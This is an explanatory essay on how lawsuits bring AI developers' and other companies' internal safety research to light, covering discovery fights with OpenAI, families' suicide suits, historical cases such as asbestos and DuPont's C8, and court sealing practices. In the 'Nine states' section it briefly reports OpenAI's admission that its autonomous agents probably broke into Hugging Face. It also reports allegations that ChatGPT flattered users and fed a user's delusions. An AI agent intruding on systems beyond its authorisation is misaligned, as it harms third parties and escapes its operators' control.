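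A plaintiff can sometimes get records quickly, as Apple did in a trade secrets case unrelated to safety. On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they had used its trade secrets to help OpenAI develop hardware. By October 13, three months later, Judge Edward Davila had granted part of Apple's request for early discovery, including testimony from three people and from OpenAI (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026)). Two weeks after that, Apple won access to more records, about employees' devices and OpenAI's recruitment, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

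### Training data and the models themselves

Developers have been more successful at limiting access to their training data, which they say is a trade secret and too large to search. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how the newspapers tried to find their articles in OpenAI's data. OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers search it on two virtual machines, which are computers they could use remotely. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other.

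The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements. OpenAI called this unreasonable. Under the compromise Cen and colleagues describe, OpenAI searches its data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. These searches will miss articles that other sites paraphrased or quoted a few words at a time, so they probably undercount the copying.

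In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over Meta's Llama models, Meta said it kept its mix of training data secret "for competitive reasons". The court limited discovery to what Cen and colleagues call post-training data, because the raw data was "massive compared to the datasets actually used". This argument works better for developers that collect more data.

A family whose son had talked to ChatGPT would probably care less about the training data than about the model itself. They would want an expert to test the version he used and see whether it gave other people similar answers. Developers often update or retire models, and Cen and colleagues note that the version responsible may no longer be available. A developer can also argue that running an old model would cost too much. Its strongest objection would be to handing over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because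 anyone who has them can run a copy.

### What happened when defendants asked for source code

Few AI lawsuits have reached a final judgment, so Cen and colleagues also studied older disputes about automated systems. They began with cases they knew, a casebook and news reports. They then followed the citations and searched with AI-assisted legal tools. For each case, they recorded the arguments the company used to resist disclosure. Their method is good for finding out what companies argue, but well-known disputes are unlikely to be typical, so it is a poor way to measure how often companies win.

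TrueAllele is a program that prosecutors use to link suspects to mixed samples of DNA. A review of all 24 proceedings in which the two sides had fought over its source code found that in 21 of them, the court did not order the company that makes the program to disclose the code.

In *Chubbs*, a 2015 case, a California appeals court decided that the defense did not need the code, because its expert already understood the method and the patents and published studies were public. A New Jersey appeals court disagreed in *Pickett* in 2021, noting that the program's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven published studies supporting it and had a financial interest in the result.

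The defense in *Pickett* could also cite a similar program called FST. An audit of FST's code had found that it left out some weak evidence in a way that could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. Nobody could have learned this from the documentation, and the auditors had the code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release. Most defendants have no such precedent and need evidence of a flaw to get the code that would reveal it, a problem Cen and colleagues call "the privatization of proof".

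A family suing OpenAI should have better odds than 3 in 24, because people accused of crimes generally have narrower rights to demand documents than people who sue, and TrueAllele's maker was not a party to those cases. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a civil case over how Idaho calculated disability budgets, the plaintiffs obtained the formula, its weights and the data behind it. They also asked for any tests the state had done of the formula's accuracy and bias, and learned that it had never done any.

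Plaintiffs who win access to documents may still be unable to check how a system works. When teachers in Houston challenged a program that scored their work, their expert saw part of the source code but couldn't reproduce the scores. Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers have and their opponents usually lack: the model, its data, internal documentation, logs of how people use it, expertise, computing power, and the software tools for running tests. They argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a developer that refuses to reveal its source code might instead offer internal test results or let an expert test the model under supervision.

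They propose a three-part test for judges. Under the first part, the request fails if the plaintiffs could prove their claim with what they already have, or if they couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has.

In the second part, the judge divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the developer. The benefit is what it would cost the plaintiffs to get equivalent access on their own, and the risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. The judge then calculates the same ratio for the least access that would let the plaintiffs reproduce the elements of their claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high as this baseline.

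Suppose the baseline is permission to send questions to a model, which is worth $100,000 to the plaintiffs and carries a risk of $50,000, a ratio of 2. The plaintiffs instead request a tool to search the training data. It is worth $300,000 to them and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a trade secret worth $100 million, so the risk is $100,000. The ratio is 3, which is above the baseline, so the request passes. A full copy of the data might be worth $1 million to them but have a one-in-ten chance of leaking the secret, a risk of $10 million. That request would fail because its ratio would be only 0.1.

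In the third part, the developer can propose a substitute it considers safer, as long as the substitute is just as useful to the plaintiffs. It could even keep everything secret and let the jury assume that the material would badly hurt its case.

No judge is obliged to use the test, and one who did would have to guess at most of the numbers, while the developer knows far more about its own risks than anyone else. The definition of benefit should also give access to a large model's weights a very high score, because the model is so expensive to reproduce, yet Cen and colleagues expect a request for weights to fail in a copyright case. Starting from the claim is more useful. In a suit over a failure to warn, the plaintiffs usually have to show what the developer knew or should have known, so the baseline would have to include some of its internal safety research.

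### Safety reviews at the Musk trial

Musk's lawsuit put OpenAI's safety practices before a jury, though he didn't claim that its products had injured anyone. He alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others had abandoned the mission of the nonprofit Musk helped found. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Because OpenAI had promised to develop AI safely, his lawyers could ask whether it had kept that promise.

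Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's safety-related "AGI readiness" team until the company disbanded it in 2024, testified in Oakland on May 7, 2026. She said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. This account comes from a summary in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). If she was right, at least one large release went ahead without the review it was supposed to have. This doesn't show what the board would have found or whether anyone in India was harmed.

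A second allegation is much weaker evidence. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. He put this to Schizer, an expert witness, who said a board could not accept such conduct. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Schizer was assuming Molo's facts were true because it wasn't his job to decide whether they were.

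Much of the other testimony was about character. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Former board members also questioned his honesty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Altman rejected the accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports his testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. OpenAI said the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk did have a commercial interest in the outcome, but Campbell and Murati had worked for OpenAI rather than for Musk.

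The trial made this testimony public within hours. The testimony covered whether OpenAI had reviewed its models and whether colleagues trusted Altman, because Musk needed that evidence to argue that the company had betrayed its mission. The results of the reviews would have mattered more to someone hurt by ChatGPT.

### The families' lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, whose teenage son had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, along with its two founders and Google. Her lawyers describe it as the first wrongful-death case against an AI company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. The case settled before the court ruled on the merits of those claims, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. No jury considered anything her lawyers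 may have learned from the company's files. Her two law firms later represented five more families against Character.AI.

Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, also died by suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. More families sued, and in November their lawyers asked the California courts to coordinate eight cases, a process much like a federal MDL. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law against deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide.

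The lawyers allege in their petition that OpenAI released ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing". They also allege that the chatbot flattered and agreed with users, stored intimate details about them and imitated human empathy, so that users came to depend on it. The lawyers expected to need "terabytes" of OpenAI's data.

In *Order Re* (2026), issued on February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases as Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the petition for coordination. Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Murphy did not record their reasons, but Raine's case was the oldest of the twelve and he had the most to lose from a delay.

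Murphy put all twelve cases on hold until a new judge took over. During the hold, the two sides still had to discuss any complaints about OpenAI's answers to earlier requests, but nobody could ask a judge to order better answers. On August 4, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), almost a year after the Raines sued.

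Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, and his estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss that case because the state case covered the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, reasoning that evidence about ChatGPT's role in one death might not settle its role in the other (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). His ruling gives a second group of lawyers a chance to request OpenAI's files, in a court that Murphy's hold did not cover.

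### "Not a product"

OpenAI's most important defense is that ChatGPT isn't a product and so isn't covered by product liability law. This could end many of these claims before discovery gets very far. In the California proceeding, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). It made the same argument in Florida, where the victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing because the gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI told the court that the chatbot "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", as Field (2026) puts it in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

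The argument is reasonable, because courts have traditionally treated information and services differently from physical products such as ladders and drugs. The Character.AI ruling does not settle whether a chatbot is a product. National Law Review says the judge treated it as one because Garcia had complained about specific design features, while Mondaq says the question remained open. Either way, she was deciding only whether Garcia's lawsuit could continue. Families can also sue for negligence, which does not require a product, but a defective-product claim usually spares them from proving that OpenAI was careless.

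In the Florida cases, OpenAI also says a chatbot's maker is not responsible when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). People suing over a mass shooting in Canada say OpenAI should have alerted the authorities. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI told a federal court in California that it shouldn't have to meet the standard for psychotherapists, who must sometimes report a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

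OpenAI is arguing in motions to dismiss that it could not have known about a user's plans. If it made that argument to a jury, the plaintiffs could reasonably ask for every record of what its monitoring systems flagged and what its staff did next. They may never see those records if the court dismisses their cases first. The Florida plaintiffs rewrote their complaints, and by November 25 OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the new versions as well (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

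Developers may also rely on Section 230, the law that Meta invoked, and on the First Amendment, but neither defense is certain to work. Section 230 protects companies from liability for what other people post, and it is harder to describe a chatbot's replies that way because the chatbot writes them itself. In Garcia's case, the judge was not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

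### Nine states

States have the money and staff for a long fight over documents. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints share long passages of text, but that each state filed separately in its own courts.

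They mainly accuse OpenAI of saying that its products were safe when they were not, especially for children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. As in Minnesota's lawsuit against the cigarette makers, such claims make the company's internal safety research relevant from the start. The states don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide to argue that OpenAI misled parents.

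For now they rely on information that was already public, including warnings from whistleblowers and OpenAI's broken promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also cite OpenAI's admission in a technical report that its agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI published that report without an order from any of these courts.

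Nine state courts are involved, so OpenAI could win a ruling on privilege in one and lose the same argument in another, as Meta did in Washington and California. The states' lawyers need only one judge to put a document in the public record.

### Safety evaluations

None of the orders described above requires a developer to hand over its reports on evaluations or red-teaming. Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves, and in red-teaming, testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behavior. The reports on these tests are the closest thing an AI developer has to DuPont's rat studies or Merck's trial data. The public has mostly had to rely on the summaries companies choose to publish when they release a model.

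It is unclear whether OpenAI has given any evaluations to the families' lawyers. If the lawyers ask for them, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that they are irrelevant to a claim that it tested ChatGPT too little. It can't plausibly argue that a few hundred reports are too many to produce after a judge made it produce 20 million conversations. If it claims the reports are trade secrets, the court would probably issue a protective order rather than let OpenAI withhold them. Privilege is a better objection if OpenAI's lawyers commissioned the tests, and OpenAI could also object that a test of one version is weak evidence about another.

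The families' claims concern suicide, delusions and violence, so tests of, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon may fall outside their cases. Iowa might be able to ask for more, because its complaint includes a count that the other seven states did not bring, over how OpenAI tests its autonomous agents.

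## How long exposure took

It is unclear when, if ever, the families suing OpenAI will see its reports on safety tests. In earlier cases, the public waited about five to 45 years to read what a company's staff had written. This wait, called the exposure lag, runs from the first internal document showing that a company knew of a hazard until litigation makes that knowledge public.

The lag has four stages. In the first, only the company knows about the hazard, because nobody outside has noticed an injury. In the second, outsiders can see the injury, but nobody has brought a lawsuit that eventually brings out the company's research. The third runs from that lawsuit until the company hands over the documents, and the fourth from then until the documents are published.

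### The asbestos letters

The letters that did most to expose the American asbestos industry were more than forty years old when a plaintiffs' lawyer found them. They belonged to Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan. In 1935 he wrote to a lawyer at another company, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", according to Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019).

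Simpson's company already knew of injured workers. ToxicDocs' *Early Compensation Claims Filed Against Raybestos-Manhattan/Raymark*, a list from a trial exhibit, includes a 1933 claim for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and 19 more claims by the end of 1939. But the first successful lawsuit against asbestos makers came only in 1973, according to Simmons Firm's *The History of Asbestos Litigation*. Over the next five years, the number of suits grew from a handful to more than 1,000, according to a November 1978 news story reposted by Common Dreams (2024).

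Defense lawyers were still persuading juries that the companies had only recently learned of the danger when Ron Motley, who represented workers, found Simpson's letters in a carton. He shared them with other lawyers and a Los Angeles Times reporter. Claims Journal dates the find to 1978 and Simmons Firm to 1977. The reporter's 1978 story quotes a judge who thought the papers reflected "a conscious effort by the industry in the 1930s" to play down the danger for fear of lawsuits. Internal industry documents also came out at congressional hearings that year, according to Multinational Monitor (1987).

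The letters could easily have disappeared. They sat in a company safe until 1969, and Simpson's son then kept them until 1974, when they went to lawyers, according to Casebriefs' *Threadgill v. Armstrong World Industries, Inc.*

### Comparing the stages

The table gives the approximate length of each stage in years.

| Case | Knowledge to visible injury | Injury to serious suit | Suit to production | Production to publication | Exposure lag |
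|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Raybestos-Manhattan) | none | 38 (1935–1973) | 5 (1973–1978) | under 1 | 43 |
| Cigarettes (Reynolds) | none | 41 (1953–1994) | 4 (1994–1998) | under 1 | 45 |
| PFAS (DuPont) | 34 (1961–1995) | 4 (1995–1999) | 2 (1999–2001) | under 1 | 40 |
| Vioxx | 1 (2000–2001) | 3 (2001–2004) | 1 (2004–2005) | under 1 | 5 |
| OxyContin | 4 (1997–2001) | under 1 | 3 (2001–2004) | 12 (2004–2016) | 19 |
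| Roundup | 16 (1999–2015) | under 2 | under 2 | under 2 | 18 |
| Instagram and Facebook | 3 (2018–2021) | 1 (2021–2022) | 3 (2022–2025) | under 1 | 7 |

For cigarettes, the count starts with Teague's cancer survey; for PFAS, with Hood's report on rat livers; for Vioxx, with the memo about the missing heart attacks; for OxyContin, with the early reports of abuse; for Roundup, with Parry's advice to run more tests; and for Meta, with the 2018 user survey. Some of the later dates are rough. For example, the cattle near DuPont's landfill fell ill sometime before the mid-1990s, and Meta produced its documents over several years. Roundup's last three stages took about two years in total.

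The longest stage varied from case to case. With C8 and Roundup, most of the time passed before outsiders had much reason to suspect the product. With asbestos and cigarettes, people knew about the injuries for decades before anyone got the companies' files. The wait for company files was also the longest stage for Vioxx. With OxyContin, the longest stage came after the state's lawyers had read the papers, because the West Virginia court sealed them. The 1997 exchange about the drug's strength took even longer to become public, 22 years. For Meta, the first and third stages were the longest, at three years each.

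Once a serious lawsuit had begun, lawyers got the documents within about five years in every case. That makes discovery look faster than it was, because a lawsuit counts as serious only if it brought out the research. Measured from 1954, when smokers first sued, the cigarette makers' third stage lasted 44 years.

### Why the numbers are soft

Whoever draws up such a table picks the first date knowing how the story ended. Hood's 1961 toxicology report on enlarged rat livers looks like the start of the C8 story because of what other scientists found later. DuPont's lag is 40 years if we count from that report, or 17 if we count from 1984, when the company found C8 in its neighbors' tap water. Both dates are defensible, because DuPont had a reason to investigate in 1961 and a reason to warn people in 1984.

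The 18-year figure for Roundup is even less reliable, because Parry only recommended more tests and scientists still dispute the hazard. The figure may measure only how long Monsanto's handling of the question stayed private.

The table also leaves out every company that has kept its research secret. If Simpson's son had thrown away his father's papers, the asbestos row might have a much later start date. We can't tell how many companies have concealed research successfully, so an average of these seven lags would be a poor estimate of how long concealment usually lasts.

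Vioxx and Meta, both fairly recent cases, have the shortest lags. Exposure may be getting faster, since email is easier to search than cartons of paper. But recent cases would have short lags anyway, because a table like this includes only hazards that have already been exposed. A company that began hiding a hazard in 2000 and manages to hide it for forty years won't appear until 2040.

### Did the delay make pollution profitable?

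DuPont paid most of its penalties long after its documents came out. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, asked whether this delay had made polluting the profitable choice. They reconstructed a May 1984 meeting at the company's headquarters, held after DuPont had found C8 in the tap water. The heads of its business units considered three options: stop using C8, keep using it and pay to reduce the emissions, or keep using it and change nothing. They changed nothing, and the company later more than doubled production.

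A memo about the meeting said that replacing C8 would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. Shapira and Zingales estimate that those profits, up to 2013, had a present value of about $1.1 billion in 1984. DuPont could have kept nearly all of that money and still cut the pollution by installing an incinerator, which the same memo said would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put the 1984 present value of building it and running it forever at $18.8 million. Running it only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using C8, would have lowered that to about $15 million.

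They then estimate the harm to the 70,000 people with the most contaminated water at $369 million, about twenty times the cost of the incinerator. They tried to keep this estimate low by counting only the six diseases on the C8 Science Panel's list and ignoring damage to the environment. However, much of the total probably comes from the 21 extra cases of kidney cancer they assume each year, and later research has cast doubt on the link between the contamination and kidney cancer. The harm could therefore be considerably smaller than they estimate.

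This uncertainty matters less for their main question, which is what the decision cost DuPont. A company that cares only about profit will skip the incinerator if

$$\text{cost of the incinerator} > p \times \text{penalties},$$

where *p* is the probability that someone catches it and makes it pay. The main penalties were the settlement with the residents, the EPA settlement in 2005 and the $670 million settlement of the injury claims in 2017. Shapira and Zingales convert these sums to their value in 1984 at 9.8 percent a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt at the time, and get about $100 million. Dividing $18.8 million by $100 million gives roughly 19 percent. If DuPont's managers thought their chance of being caught was lower than that, polluting without an incinerator was the cheaper choice.

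The break-even chance of getting caught may have been higher than estimated. The estimate puts the residents' settlement at $107 million plus about $350 million, but the Los Angeles Times put the whole settlement at no more than $342 million. With the lower figure, the penalties were worth about $81 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have paid for itself only if the chance of getting caught was above 23 percent. The estimate also assumes that the incinerator would have spared DuPont all the penalties, but by 1984 the plant had been using C8 for 33 years, so the company would probably have had to pay for some of the earlier pollution anyway.

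### What a delay is worth

A penalty due later costs a company less today because it can invest the money in the meantime. If the penalty is *P*, the annual interest rate is *r* and the delay is *t* years, the present value is

$$\frac{P}{(1+r)^t}.$$

At an interest rate of 9.8 percent, a $1 billion penalty has a present value of $627 million if it is due in five years, $297 million if due in 13 years, $116 million in 23 years, and $46 million in 33 years. Shapira and Zingales use this rate but write that $1 billion in 2017 was equivalent to $100 million in 1984, when the correct figure is $46 million. Their $100 million is about right for the penalties they list, because DuPont paid some of them earlier, in the 2000s.

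They also consider what would have happened if DuPont had faced the penalties sooner. Penalties imposed ten years sooner would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have paid only if the chance of getting caught was below 7.4 percent. Penalties imposed twenty years sooner would have been worth about $650 million (the article says $746 million), and that threshold would have dropped to about 3 percent.

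These results depend heavily on the interest rate, which was unusually high in 1984. At 4 percent, a $1 billion penalty 33 years away has a present value of $274 million. A company making the same decision when rates are low gains much less by waiting.

The delay also protected the people who made the decision. By the time news about C8 began to emerge, many of DuPont's 1984 directors had retired or died. Shapira and Zingales report that they searched the press coverage for all thirty and found only one mentioned, for his role in designing a chemical safety law.

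Courts could remove much of the advantage of delay by charging a company interest on what it owes, counted from when the victims' claims arose. But many states cap this interest, and most courts award simple interest, which falls further behind compound interest every year. Shapira and Zingales suggest compound interest at the company's borrowing rate.

### Was the chance of getting caught below 19 percent?

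Nobody knows what odds DuPont's managers had in mind, or whether they thought about odds at all. Shapira and Zingales argue that the chance must have looked small, because four unlikely things had to happen before DuPont paid so much:

- a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies took the farmer's case
- DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails because they had not realized that the other side could obtain them
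- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical check-ups before they became ill
- the residents' lawyers used settlement money to pay people for blood tests and interviews, which made the large health study possible

The chance of all four events happening is not a very good guide to how likely DuPont was to be caught. If each had an independent 50 percent chance, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time, but almost any real sequence of events looks improbable if you multiply the chances of its details together. DuPont could also have been caught in other ways. For example, 3M announced in 2000 that it would phase out the chemical, which might have led another lawyer to the same files. Some of the four events also affected how much DuPont paid more than whether it was caught.

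The evidence from the EPA is better. In 1991 the agency offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks late, and it received about 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. Companies had evidently been withholding a great deal, and a manager in 1984 had good reason to think DuPont could do the same.

It is less clear that the managers expected a huge penalty. The main evidence that they did is a document in which someone at DuPont called C8 the company's "number one legal issue". Shapira and Zingales place that phrase in the 1980s at one point and in the early 1990s at another, so it may have been written after the meeting. The 1984 memo also recorded a consensus that C8 was not a health hazard at low levels over a long time. The managers may have rejected the incinerator because they believed this, rather than because they thought they would get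 away with polluting. So although the calculation is good evidence that polluting could have been profitable for DuPont, it is weak evidence of the company's reasons for doing it.

### Lawsuits and the life of an AI model

An MDL can take years. The federal social media litigation had begun by November 2022, but the states' case against Meta did not go to trial until August 2026. In the firefighting foam MDL, 3M settled with water suppliers in 2023 but did not reach an agreement with people who had fallen ill until November 2026. Documents from the Roundup MDL were becoming public by March 2017, and more than nine years later people were still suing Monsanto in state courts. These are among the largest product cases in the country, so most others are probably shorter.

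Documents can become public before an MDL ends. The first Monsanto emails came out about two years after IARC classified glyphosate, and the school districts' brief about Meta came out about three years after that litigation began. But two or three years may be a long time in the life of an AI model.

Suppose a developer keeps a chatbot model in service for 18 months. Someone is injured in the first month and sues at once, and the lawyers get the company's test reports two years later, about as quickly as Bilott got DuPont's files. The model has then been out of service for about seven months. If the lawyers need three years to get the reports, it has been out of service for about 19 months.

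Reports about a retired model could still help people who use its successor, if the developer tests both in the same way. They would come too late to warn anyone about the model that caused the injury.

Injuries from chatbots could become visible much sooner than those from C8 did, because a family may be able to read a relative's chatbot conversations soon after a death. Slower harms would be harder to spot. If people gradually become dependent on chatbots, they may go through several models before anyone connects the problem to the first one.

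## Protective orders and sealing: how produced documents stay secret

West Virginia's lawyers had Purdue's papers by 2004, but the public could not read them until 2016. After a company produces documents, a protective order can keep secret what the two sides exchange, and sealing can keep secret what they file with the court. The legal standard for sealing is much stricter than the one for a protective order, but judges usually grant both.

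### Good cause and compelling reasons

The "good cause" needed for a protective order can be as simple as sparing a party embarrassment or undue expense. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such an order does not violate the First Amendment. Keith Rhinehart, who led a small religious group, had sued the newspaper for defamation. The trial judge made the group hand over information about its donors and members, but barred the newspaper from publishing what it learned that way. The Court upheld the order partly because the newspaper could still publish the same facts if its reporters found them elsewhere, and partly because discovery had not traditionally been open to the public.

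Court records have been open since the earliest days of the United States. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, explain that most federal appeals courts therefore require "compelling" reasons to seal them. Damage to a company's reputation is not a compelling reason. The judge must explain the decision on the record and seal no more than necessary, even if neither side objects to sealing.

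Courts disagree about how strong a reason is needed to seal filings that will not decide the case. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), car owners suing Chrysler had asked a judge to make the company warn other owners about an alleged electrical defect while the lawsuit continued. A safety group asked to see the sealed documents about this request. The trial judge required only good cause for keeping them secret, because the request would not end the case. A federal appeals court in California disagreed and required compelling reasons whenever a motion is "more than tangentially related to the merits". A dispute over how many email accounts a company must search would usually still need only good cause, so a memo attached to that kind of motion is easier to keep secret.

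### The company's own stamp

Judges usually sign a blanket order, as in Kentucky's suit against Purdue, rather than consider good cause one document at a time. The company's lawyers then stamp documents "confidential" as they produce them. Claims Journal traces the practice to the asbestos litigation, when defense lawyers faced a flood of demands for internal records and overworked judges were ready to help.

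Plaintiffs can challenge a confidentiality stamp, and the company must then justify it, as the American Association for Justice, a plaintiffs' lawyers' group, points out. But the plaintiffs' lawyers first have to find the document, object and negotiate, and winning rarely helps their client, because the lawyers can already use the document in the case. If a company stamps 100,000 documents and each challenge takes five minutes, one lawyer would need about four years to challenge them all. The release of the Monsanto emails in 2017 was unusual because the company missed its deadline to defend the stamps.

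*Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.2 million federal cases from 2005 to 2014. The two sides jointly requested about 45 percent of the protective orders, and judges granted 95 to 97 percent of these joint requests, depending on the year. More than half of the judges who considered at least 25 such requests never refused one. Appeals courts are split on whether a judge must check for good cause when both sides agree. Three require the check, and two largely accept the parties' word.

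The General Motors ignition switch case shows how a protective order that nobody checks can keep a safety defect secret. Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died after her Chevrolet stalled on a Georgia highway. Her parents sued, and in December 2011 the court entered a protective order agreed to by both sides. The parents' side discovered that the car had a defective ignition switch and that some people at GM had long known about it. The company had quietly replaced the switch in newer cars. The order barred the parents from warning other drivers. GM recalled 2.6 million vehicles in 2014, and investigators eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths. Some of those people had died before the Meltons learned of the defect, but a former chief lawyer at the federal car safety agency said the agency could have acted sooner if it had seen the evidence.

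### What judges seal

Engstrom and colleagues studied how judges handle requests to seal by using machine learning to search the records of more than two million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2011. About 3 percent of the cases contained a sealed document, as did 10 percent of those that reached summary judgment, when a judge considers deciding the case without a trial. Judges granted about 90 percent of requests to seal. The other side opposed only one request in 14 and did not respond to three-quarters of them.

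A high success rate might only mean that lawyers ask when they have good reasons. So the researchers read more than 600 of the orders:

- just over half cited no legal test
- about 10 percent tried to apply the law to the facts
- 3 percent included a specific finding of fact
- about 40 percent were a party's own draft, which the judge had signed with little or no change

More than half of the orders sealed entire filings. Even at summary judgment, in circuits that clearly require compelling reasons, 32 percent relied on good cause. The figures show that most judges did not give the explanation the law requires. A judge may have a sound reason and not write it down, so we cannot tell from these figures how many of the documents should have been public. The cases are also old, and practice may have changed.

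Some judges may be applying the wrong test for sealing because their local rules misstate it. In Chicago's federal court, a local rule allows sealing for good cause, though the appeals court above it requires a compelling interest. In Nebraska, nobody has to ask for sealing if a protective order already covers the document. Only 11 federal districts, or 12 percent, have a rule that gives the correct test for civil cases, according to research by David Ardia excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). *Contracting for Confidential Discovery* (Endo, 2020) examined how courts handled 100 protective orders that parties proposed in January 2018, and found that the courts often mixed up the two tests and relied on boilerplate.

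A 2019 Reuters investigation searched the 115 largest federal product-liability MDLs for evidence about dangerous products. Levine (2019), one of the reporters, told Congress that over 20 years judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of the largest cases, which involved nearly 250,000 claims of death or injury. *Court Secrecy in Drug Product Liability Cases* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2019) reports that judges gave no explanation in 85 percent of the cases where they sealed such evidence. In nearly a third of the 115 MDLs, judges let the parties file crucial motions entirely under seal.

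The reporters identified sealed evidence from passages left unredacted and from public filings that described it. They counted only clear instances, so they probably missed some. But evidence can be relevant to safety without revealing a hidden danger, so their count might include reassuring studies.

Sealing can also keep a warning from people who have never heard of the lawsuit. In October 2000, nine-year-old Gus Barber died in Montana when his mother's Remington rifle fired as she released the safety. She said her finger was nowhere near the trigger. Another Montana family had already sued over the same model after a shooting twelve years earlier, but the federal court had sealed the file. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the file contained evidence that Remington had known of the defect for decades. Gus's father, who persuaded a judge to unseal part of the file in 2012, believes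 his son might have lived if it had been open. His belief assumes that an open file would have warned the family or led Remington to fix the rifle.

### Why plaintiffs' lawyers go along

Plaintiffs' lawyers want the documents quickly. Most also work for a share of what the client wins, so they usually earn nothing extra by making a document public. Their clients may have medical bills they can't pay until the case ends. Ellen Relkin, a New York plaintiffs' lawyer, told Reuters that lawyers have to balance public disclosure against a prompt result for the victims (Claims Journal (2019)).

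A company can also pay a plaintiff for secrecy. Suppose the house painter's claim against the paint-stripper company is worth $2 million, and the company expects another $10 million in claims if the toxicologist's memo becomes public. It could pay him $5 million to settle secretly and still save $7 million. He would be $3 million better off, and his lawyer's share would rise too. The other injured painters would be worse off, but they have no say in the settlement.

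A lawyer who dislikes such an offer still has a duty to the client. Steven Nemeroff settled a lawsuit over the painkiller Zomax on terms that concealed information about its risks. He told The Washington Post in 1988 that the defendants "have a gun to your head" because his client wanted full compensation and he had to respect that.

### How the Zyprexa papers got out

Eli Lilly, which makes the schizophrenia drug Zyprexa, had produced confidential documents in multidistrict litigation before Judge Jack Weinstein in Brooklyn. One of the plaintiffs' experts was David Egilman, a doctor who later helped write the study of Merck's ghostwriters. The protective order barred him from sharing the documents. If someone subpoenaed them in another case, he had to notify Lilly and give it a reasonable chance to object.

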